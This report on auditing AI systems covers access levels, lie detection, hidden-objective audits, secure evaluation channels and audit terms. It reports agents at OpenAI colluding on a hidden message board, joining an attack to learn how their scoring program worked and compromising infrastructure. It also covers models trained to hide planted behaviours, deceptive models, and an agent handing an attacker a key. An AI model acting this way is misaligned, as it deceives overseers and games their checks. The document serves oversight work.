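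Internal access can matter more when the question is whether a model is sensitive to a concept at all. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test that changes the model's internal values along a direction representing the concept, then checks whether the prediction changes. The test often found substantial bias where a black-box comparison had found little. Varying the inputs in a different way also revealed the bias, so the original comparison missed it partly because it used the wrong inputs. An auditor should therefore try more than one way of wording the queries before asking for internal access.

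#### Detecting faked answers

In the second task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's genuine response to some other input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this task. They chose each substitute to reverse the prediction while keeping about the same confidence.

The auditor's score was its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen faked answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1.00.

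The auditor scored about 0.50 when it saw only the final predictions, regardless of how many queries it made or how large the probe was, because a yes or no alone contains no information about the input that produced it. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but mainly when the auditor had access to the model's internal layers.

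The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version of the experiment, the developer swapped in the most similar input that had the opposite prediction. These substitutes were borderline cases with scores near zero, so an auditor who could see the raw scores caught nearly all of them.

#### Detecting lies

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged simple factual statements, sometimes after being instructed to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had that instruction and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The auditor saw the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

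The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

A developer might refuse to reveal any hidden layer and offer more transcripts instead. With 100 transcripts and no hidden layer, the auditor scores 0.73 on average. Adding one hidden layer raises this to 0.92, slightly more than the 0.90 reached by collecting thirty times as many transcripts. With both the hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, the auditor scores 0.98.

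The models behind this average differed widely, though. About 1,000 transcripts made up for the missing layer for Mistral, but Gemma needed all 3,000. For Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 were not enough, and Qwen's shortfall was large (0.88 against 0.98). An auditor of Mistral could therefore accept the developer's offer, while an auditor of Qwen should insist on access to the layer. A rule about required access that is based on tests of one model may be wrong for another.

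These scores are all for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something hazardous when the user announces a harmful purpose. When models lied by picking a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. When the probe had access to hidden layers, training it on more transcripts made it slightly worse on average at detecting new kinds of lie. The researchers suspect the probe had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found nothing should say which kinds of lie it has detected before.

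#### Limits of the experiment

Running this method requires full access and the right answers, so it can help plan an audit but can't replace one. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and the third used a single benchmark. Another kind of probe might get more out of the same resources, but some charts report the best of 64 runs, which makes the auditor look better than it usually would be. The scale of access stops at the hidden layers, leaving out fine-tuning, training data and documents, which are much of what Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have.

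I trust the experiment's ordering of the three tasks most, because there is a good reason for each task's place in it. The exact exchange rates are unlikely to hold elsewhere.

### Searching for something unknown

In those three tasks the auditor knew what to look for. Auditors of frontier models often have to check for harmful tendencies that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers can test whether auditors can do this by planting a tendency in a model and not telling them what it is.

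For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had teams with different levels of access audit the same model. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the team that could only send queries did not. People who ask for white-box access often have this kind of result in mind. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the comparison which made the difference. The comparison also covered only one model.

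By contrast, the best black-box tools did better than the white-box tools in a larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret political loyalty, in 56 versions of a language model and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each version with different tools and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 percent by having a second model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. One white-box tool, which pushed the model's internal values towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent.

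An auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box tool, so the access itself can't have been the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected its tools, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to turn good evidence into a guess. A more skilled auditor might have learned more from the same internals. The black-box gains were largest for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and largely disappeared for models that had learned it from examples and then had the stronger training against confessing.

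An auditor looking for an unknown problem should ask for training data as well as internals, and for an interface that accepts raw text as well as chat messages. An auditor who isn't sure whether an offer of access is enough can rehearse the audit on a similar model with a planted flaw. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a careful design for such a rehearsal. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could query medical prediction models only through a tool that hid the planted flaw and answered in the same form whether or not there was one. The tool returned log-odds, a form of the probability behind a prediction. Many people would call that grey-box access, despite the paper's title. Because people use these labels differently, a rehearsal should copy exactly what the real interface will return.

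### Access levels for frontier models

Auditors and companies negotiating access to a frontier model need shorthand for what the company is offering. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it.

- Access Level 1 is black-box access with limited information. Evaluators can query versions without safety training, read the model's written reasoning and switch off its filters. They get the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), an outline of the training data and the company's assertions about its own tests. This might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
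- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, the filters' responses and a detailed description of how the company ran its tests. It might suit a model with a significant jump in capability.
- Access Level 3 adds activations, gradients, direct access to the filters, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the company's full test reports. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

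The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, and the third allows longer. Charnock and colleagues think the levels correspond to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. In January 2026, they considered Level 2 clearly feasible for companies and knew of no outside evaluator who had received white-box access to a closed frontier model.

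Level 1 works only if skilled prompting can bring out everything that matters and the company's assertions are true. OpenAI once told METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR had no way to check this. Level 2 relies less on prompting but still depends on the company's own account of its tests. Level 3 lets evaluators check that account against full reports, if they have the time and skill to use them. None of the levels includes a way to find out whether the company has withheld something.

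Charnock and colleagues say that the three parts of access don't appear to be substitutes for one another, whereas Goyal and colleagues say that auditors can sometimes trade access for data. They disagree less than this suggests, because Charnock and colleagues accept that output probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation by giving steadier results from fewer samples. Their example of a trade that doesn't work involves a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Even the full training dataset may not help a black-box evaluator find one. Whether a trade works depends on whether the extra data could contain the evidence the auditor needs.

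Time and documents are also no substitute for access to the model. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

### AI Assurance Levels

The four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues start with how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, then describe the access and effort needed to reach that confidence. They cover the whole company, because an audit can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the risk. For example, an auditor might find a public chatbot well protected while staff use a riskier version internally, or test a model shortly before the company gives it new tools.

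| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, output scores, some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
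| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing power, detailed safety documents, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
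| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, physical tests of hardware | That no unknown flaw exists in long-studied security methods | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

The levels support different claims in an audit report. At AAL-1, an auditor might say that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The auditor would need AAL-3 to say that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027,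 if heavy investment began soon.

The labels don't correspond exactly to the access levels. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 queries as black-box but include the scores behind each output, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box. This is another reason for an agreement to list the actual permissions.

### From question to access

The table below gives the least access that could be enough to answer some common audit questions. Unless the question is about deception, the table assumes that the organisation supplies the real system and genuine records. Several of the questions can be answered without access to the model.

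| Audit question | Minimum access | What the answer still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system give two groups different results? | Black-box queries, or outputs for a large sample of real cases with each person's group | Whether the sample resembles the people the system acts on |
| Is it wrong more often about one group? | The same, plus what actually happened in each case | Whether the recorded outcomes are themselves fair and accurate |
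| Can an ordinary user get harmful output from it? | Black-box queries to the version in use | How hard the auditor tried; a failed search doesn't prove safety |
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | Black-box access to a version without them; fine-tuning for a firmer answer | The auditor's skill at bringing out hidden abilities |
| Is the developer returning the model's real answers? | Raw scores and hidden layers | Whether the developer could fake those too |
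| Is the model lying? | Word probabilities and at least one hidden layer, with known lies for comparison | Whether the detector works on this kind of lie |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Varied black-box queries to start with; internals and training data if they find nothing | The auditor's skill; no current method is reliable |
| Is the version the auditor tested the one people use? | Grey-box access and repeated checks on the version in use | Whether the company changes it between checks |
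| Why did the developer choose this target, this data or this cut-off? | Design documents and the staff who made the decision | Whether the records are complete and staff can speak freely |
| Did the organisation run the safety or bias checks it planned? | Code, test logs and someone who can explain them | Whether anyone altered or withheld the logs |
| Did anyone consider the people the system affects? | Meeting notes, earlier drafts and staff interviews, checked with those people | Whether the organisation wrote its reasons down at the time |
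| Has the company trained or used a model it hasn't disclosed? | Full records of computing power and authority to look anywhere (AAL-3) | Whether the monitoring itself is sound |
| Is the company deliberately deceiving its auditors? | Independent teams, surprise inspections and hardware checks (AAL-4) | Methods that are not yet ready |

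## Technical and physical ways to give access safely

In February 2023 Meta gave copies of its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, blame the leak on human and technical errors made worse by weak protection. Nobody can recall a model once it is on the internet. Developers therefore look for ways to let auditors work with a model while the weights stay under the developer's control.

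Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, group the technical safeguards under five headings, which can serve as questions about any channel:

- Input privacy: can one side see what the other puts in, such as weights or test questions?
- Output privacy: could someone work backwards from the results to those secrets?
- Input verification: is the model or the data genuine?
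- Output verification: did the machine really run the agreed analysis?
- Flow governance: who decides which analyses may run and who receives the results?

### Research interfaces

Structured access lets outsiders run agreed analyses through a controlled channel without being given the model. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to identify the least access that outsiders would need through such a channel to do useful safety research.

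A research interface works like the one paying customers use to query a model, but it offers more commands. An auditor might send a thousand prompts and request the activations of one layer, or upload 500 examples to fine-tune a copy of the model on the company's servers. Tlaie and Farrell call the strongest version "de facto white-box" access, because the auditor can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters.

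The auditor can't see the weights, but the company can see the auditor's tests because its servers receive every prompt. The company also has to build and maintain the extra commands, and the auditor can use only those the company has built. Bucknall and Trager found it largely unclear which functions researchers would need most. An interface can also leak information about the model. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which outsiders reconstructed part of a commercial language model through its ordinary query interface. A richer interface gives an attacker more to exploit.

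Companies already sell some of these functions, including fine-tuning, to ordinary customers. Full research interfaces to closed frontier models are still mostly a proposal.

### Secure rooms and company machines

An auditor can also work in a secure room at the company, on a machine that can reach the model and the internal records but can't send anything out. The company has less control if it issues the auditor a laptop instead. It can block copying, log every command and wipe the laptop remotely, but it can't stop someone from photographing the screen.

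On-site access suits open-ended work. An auditor who finds something odd in a log can ask the engineer at the next desk about it, which no remote system allows. But the company can watch the auditor work, and each visit takes a lot of staff time on both sides. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible".

On-site access had happened at least once by the following summer, when METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR was not paid and found that 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. Working on site therefore doesn't guarantee that records are genuine, and an auditor needs a second source, such as server logs, to check them against.

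### Remote execution

With remote execution, the auditor sends a program to the data and gets back only approved results. OpenMined built its open-source software PySyft for this. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that OpenMined has deployed its infrastructure with Anthropic, the UK institute and the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online.

Rotterdam could have used such a system instead of withholding its training data. The Lighthouse reporters wanted to know how often the welfare model was wrong about men and about women, and a request might have gone like this:

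1. The city puts the real records, including the results of past fraud investigations, on a server it controls. It gives the reporters a mock file with the same columns and invented people.
2. The reporters write a short program that takes the people whom investigators cleared and counts how many men and how many women the model would have put in its top tenth. They fix its bugs on the mock file.
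3. They submit the program with a note on its purpose and the numbers it should return.
4. A reviewer reads the code to make sure that it returns only group totals and has no hidden way to copy out individual records.
5. The server runs the program on the real records, which the reporters never see.
6. The reviewer checks the output. If a group is so small that a total could identify someone, the reviewer withholds that figure or adds a little random noise.
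7. The reporters receive the result, for instance that the model would have flagged 8 percent of the cleared men and 12 percent of the cleared women. The server keeps a log of the request, the code and the decision.

Checking each result separately isn't enough to protect privacy. Suppose one approved request shows that the model flagged 12 people in a district, and another, which leaves out one particular resident, shows that it flagged 11. Anyone who sees both results knows that the model flagged that resident. Differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise to results, limits what such comparisons can reveal, but each further request either weakens the protection or requires more noise.

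The reviewer is the other weak point. If the city employs the reviewer, the city can reject an awkward question or delay it for months. An outside reviewer, deadlines and written reasons for each refusal would help. Remote execution is also slow for exploratory work, since every new idea requires another submission. The reporters would still have to trust that the city had loaded the genuine records.

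### Secure enclaves

Remote execution hides the organisation's data from the auditor, but the organisation can read the auditor's program, a serious drawback when the program contains test questions that a developer could train on. A secure enclave can hide each side's secrets from the other. It is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the machine's owner can't read it.

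Before sending anything to the enclave, the developer and the auditor both inspect the program that will run there. The chip then signs a statement of which program it has loaded, a step called attestation. If that is the program they inspected, the developer sends in its encrypted model and the auditor sends in its encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and releases only the results that both sides agreed to release.

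*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Falcon, Wagh and colleagues, describes a small pilot of this by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the test took place in 2024 and that both sides used public material, namely the old open model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset. The pilot produced useful feedback on security and ease of use, but the enclave had no secret material to protect.

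That changed on August 27, 2026, when Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. Its partners were OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing. The test is good evidence that enclaves can handle a commercial model and real confidential benchmarks. However, Flash Lite is Google's lightest tier, and a fixed set of questions is much easier to isolate than an investigation in which the auditor keeps changing approach. NIST also plans to use PySyft for evaluations and to draw on the results for voluntary standards.

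An enclave shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that users have to rely on the manufacturer's secret keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. The method also needs particular graphics processors and doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. If the enclave releases only a score, the auditor can't read the model's answers and may miss that a badly worded question spoiled the test.

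Cryptographic methods can replace the special chip. Computers can calculate on data that stays encrypted throughout, or several computers can each work on a fragment of the data that is meaningless on its own. According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), both approaches add significant overhead, and much of the overhead in the second comes from the messages the computers must exchange.

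### Is the audited model the one in use?

Even a sound audit is useless if the provider runs a different model from the one audited. Song lists ways in which a provider could quietly save money after an audit, such as serving a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights less precisely, skipping layers, cutting off long conversations, shortening the model's reasoning or returning a cached answer to a similar question. This can happen without dishonesty, since an engineer who compresses the model a month later may not realise that the audit no longer applies.

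The easiest check is to repeat some of the audit's queries through ordinary customer accounts, which the company can't connect to the auditor, and compare the answers. This may catch a company that always substitutes another model, but it won't reliably catch one that does so occasionally, because a good answer from a cheaper model can look the same as one from the model it replaced.

With inside access, an auditor can start by recording a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. The auditor can later compare it with the hash of the file on the production servers. A match shows that the file is the same, but not that the servers used it for a given reply. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check that, using a compact fingerprint of the activations the model computes as it produces the reply. A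 checker recomputes the activations and sees whether they match. Song objects that such methods need the weights, the full text the model received and sometimes the random seed, none of which a customer has. An auditor at a company machine could have all of them, so the objection matters less for audits than for checks by the public.

#### Provable inference

A cryptographic proof lets someone check that a particular model generated a reply, without seeing the weights or trusting the provider's machines. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve, built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. For each reply, the provider then produces a proof that the committed model generated it. The proof is zero-knowledge,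 meaning that the checker learns nothing about the weights beyond the fact that this claim is true.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026) gives the figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Making the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Producing the proof is much more demanding, with an overhead per graphics processor of about 72 times compared with running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

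Nobody will prove every reply at that price, but an audit doesn't need every reply. If the auditor picked one reply in a thousand after the provider had sent it, the proofs would add roughly 7 percent to the computing bill. Suppose a provider used a cheaper model for 1 percent of its replies. The chance that 500 randomly chosen replies would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or better than 99 percent. The auditor should choose from ordinary users' traffic, since a provider could otherwise keep the audited model for the auditor alone.

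Honest providers might fail such a check, though. Song explains that FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas real services use faster, approximate arithmetic. The two can give different results on long texts or when two next words are almost equally likely, and then the provider cannot produce a valid proof. An auditor would have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. Pogorelec also reports Anthropic's warning that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code may not match exactly, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

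Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, leaves the production model unchanged and checks random samples of its computation. If a share σ of the computation is wrong and the proof covers *k* random samples, the chance of detecting the error is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. With half the computation wrong, ten samples would detect it 99.9 percent of the time. Song uses 105 samples in each of three pools to allow for a provider that retries a huge number of times. At the default setting, however, a provider could skip just under half the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation requires 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much proving work. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, so the method is far from usable on frontier models.

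Proofs are easier when the model's weights are public. *Sable* (2026) describes an auditor's proof for open-weight models that isn't zero-knowledge. With a closed model, about 20,000 such proofs would reveal the weights.

All these systems establish which model answered, but an auditor still has to assess how good it is. They also cover only what the provider committed to. Song leaves out separate models that filter or summarise the answers, unless the provider makes a commitment for each one.

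Proofs about training could also show, for example, whether a developer kept certain data out or used no more computing power than it declared, but they are much further off. Existing systems have handled only small networks or light fine-tuning, and a frontier training run is far larger. For now, auditors have to rely on logs and records of computing power.

### RUSI's framework for choosing safeguards

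Someone still has to decide which channel is safe enough for each kind of access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, ran a taskforce on this with funding from Google. Its May 2026 report, by Hurel and colleagues, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and cybersecurity. It covers outside evaluations of closed frontier models but not open models or access by regulators.

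The framework has three parts. The first describes the access by level, using the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, and by type. The types are querying the model, reading its internals, changing them, and seeing its configuration, its training and evaluation data, its connected tools or the hardware it runs on.

The second part is a matrix that sets each type of access against the ways it could go wrong. There are seven risks:

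- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

An eighth column covers a possible outcome, weaponisation, which means using the model to do real harm. A risk is "high" where the attack would be much harder without that type of access, "medium" where the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" where it helps only indirectly. Reading a model's internals, for example, carries a high risk of theft and a medium risk of bypassed safeguards. Permission to change them scores worst overall, with high ratings for manipulation, bypassed safeguards, weaponisation and lingering access.

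The third part sets out safeguards and who is responsible for them. The developer is always responsible for technical controls, while responsibility for contract terms is always shared. To guard against stolen credentials, the developer supplies hardware security keys and grants only the permissions needed, and both sides train staff, watch for unusual activity and agree to report breaches. To keep access from outlasting the work, the developer makes logins expire automatically and both sides follow a checklist when the work ends.

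The matrix is a good checklist for a negotiation, but its ratings shouldn't decide the outcome. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical and the examples don't necessarily come from outside evaluations. The ratings also include risk that exists without outside access. For example, querying a model is rated "high" for bypassed safeguards, but any customer can already try to bypass the safeguards of a released model.

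The taskforce wants the field to agree on terms for access, develop common standards for granting and revoking it, and share information about incidents so that evidence can gradually replace expert opinion in the matrix.

### Security on the auditor's side

Auditors hold passwords, transcripts and knowledge of unreleased models, and any of these can leak. METR has described how it protected such material as of February 2026. It sorted information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", and put the level in the name of each document and chat channel so that staff didn't have to remember it.

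At METR, an unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people know which company made it. Only the researchers evaluating that model can see its output. New employees have background checks and practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview. In its policy, METR warns about slips that are easy to overlook, such as a calendar entry shown on a meeting-room display, a bet on a prediction market, or a truthful statement that METR lacks access to one model when that reveals something about another. Staff can log in to most services only from approved devices. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year, and outside experts give it ongoing feedback.

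METR (2026) disclosed on August 31 that an attacker had nonetheless obtained one of its access keys. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app the researcher had written with AI help. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login page, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server and got the key by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice the activity because it was used to heavy traffic and odd error messages, and because it wasn't paying for the credits, no bill or spending limit alerted it.

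In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer. The database was meant to hold only results from public models, but some output from sensitive models had been included by mistake. METR took the service down after a tip-off about the attackers, then restored it without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found the bug and reported it for a reward.

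METR says it found no sign that the attackers reached sensitive information in either case. A security consultancy, Calif, confirmed its findings on the stolen key. Keeping sensitive material separate worked in March, since the stolen key gave access only to public models. It failed in May because someone had put data in the wrong place, though luck and a stranger's honesty made up for the mistake. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public services onto separate infrastructure and added alerts for unusual spending.

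Both cases favour channels that leave the auditor holding less data. A transcript that stays on the developer's server can't leak from the auditor's database. But the developer then controls the evidence, and the auditor may be unable to show anyone else the basis for a finding.

### Comparing the channels

| Channel | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden | Main cost | How it can fail | Use so far |
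|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Query, inspect internals or fine-tune with the commands provided | Weights, from the auditor | Building and maintaining the commands | Missing functions; company sees the tests; gradual leakage | Some functions on sale; full versions mostly proposed |
| Secure room or company machine | Explore records, run analyses and question staff | Little from the auditor, but nothing leaves without approval | Staff time on both sides | Fake or incomplete records; company watches the work | METR at OpenAI for six days in 2026 |
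| Remote execution | Run approved programs on real data | Individual records, from the auditor | Review of every request | Biased or slow reviewer; repeated queries expose a person | OpenMined deployments with several organisations |
| Secure enclave | Run agreed tests on a closed model | Weights, from the auditor; tests, from the developer | Special chips and engineering | Flaws in the chip; auditor can't look into odd results | 2024 pilot with public material; Gemini Flash Lite in 2026 |
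| Proof of inference | Check which model produced a reply | Weights, from everyone who checks | About 72 to 94 times normal computation for FlashProve | Honest replies without a valid proof; parts outside the commitment | Prototypes tested on open models |

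## Agreeing on scope, independence and publication

Once engineers have built a safe channel for access, the auditor and the company still have to agree on how the auditor may use it. The terms include who the auditor is, who pays, which questions are in scope, how long the work lasts, whom the auditor may interview, what the company may remove from the report, what happens when they disagree, and who can end the arrangement. A law that compels an audit settles some of these terms, but a voluntary agreement has to settle all of them, and the company has more bargaining power because it can refuse access.

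The most detailed recent examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both brought evaluators into their offices in 2026.

### Which questions, and for how long

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which a team studied the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions. Three were short factual questions, such as which models took part and what instructions they had. The other four were what the agents did and in what order, whether they worked together, how they reasoned, and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI set the period the team could examine, June 26 to July 13.

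*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the team's Redwood member, Greenblatt (2026), lists substantial exclusions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were. The scope also excluded agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. The team found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had shared a message board and that 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the program that scored their test worked. Because of the exclusions, the team could not say whether OpenAI should have prevented this.

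A narrow scope was sensible for three people with a few days, and they published what it excluded. But an audit can give a company credibility on matters the auditor never examined. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. An agreement should specify how the company may describe the audit and allow the auditor to publicly correct misleading descriptions.

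The investigators learned more because OpenAI extended their access. It first planned for two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August, once to clear up their questions about the data and once to fill gaps they had noted in a draft. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a broader set, and by the end they had reviewed about 1,300. They learned only on that visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a phase in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. The extra four days depended on OpenAI's goodwill, so an auditor would be safer with a written right to extend the work if the first batch of data proves incomplete.

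Scope can also shrink during an assessment. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Amodei had said in September that Anthropic would redouble its safety work, and the check could have given outsiders some evidence on whether it had. Readers know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

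An agreement can easily leave out repairs. METR and Redwood also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. The two sides could have scheduled a day in advance for METR to check the patches.

### Records and interviews

The investigators at OpenAI had no access to the main model, which the company said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers too. They also could not search the company's systems directly, so they had to request datasets and wait for OpenAI's staff to supply them.

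That let OpenAI select the evidence, so METR tested the selection. It drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched its transcripts for the run that had written each one. From the matches, METR estimated that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. OpenAI had also supplied the message board data, so this was a check for gaps, not for deliberate fraud. Auditors still have good reason to ask for two records of the same events.

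The team also depended on OpenAI to read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. OpenAI gave them a version without the cybersecurity filters that had blocked their work, and raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. But about 5 percent of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The team found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied. An agreement could let auditors repeat part of such an analysis with another developer's open-weight model, run on the audited company's machines so that the transcripts stay there.

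To understand what the data left out, the team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had put the datasets together. METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic. In both cases staff seem to have talked fairly freely, but that may not last. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the labs and evaluators are discussing measures that include having a lab's own employees observe embedded teams as they work. The labs want to prevent leaks of intellectual property. An engineer with doubts about a release is unlikely to mention them in front of a colleague assigned to observe, so auditors should insist on choosing whom to interview and on speaking to them alone.

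### Choosing and paying the auditor

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks its evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models, including how tests can go wrong, and to be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, though each company can choose its own.

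Anthropic has chosen METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Accenture, the consultancy that helped build Rotterdam's welfare model. It pays Accenture, and in December 2025 the two companies had also announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's business clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter called for frontier companies to do no other significant business with their evaluators, and this arrangement does not seem to meet that condition. Accenture may still do competent work, but a harsh finding could put a commercial relationship at risk, so a favourable one deserves less weight.

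OpenAI's four assessors are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Hiring several makes it harder for one friendly evaluator to shape the overall assessment, and it lets the assessors compare findings if their contracts allow it. It also makes each of them easier to replace.

There are few assessors, and METR appears on both companies' lists. According to Reuters, the parties have discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This is a reasonable way to keep secrets from reaching other labs if the rule applies only to individuals. Applying it to whole organisations would do harm, because an organisation tied to one company would depend more on that company and could no longer tell whether its practices were unusual.

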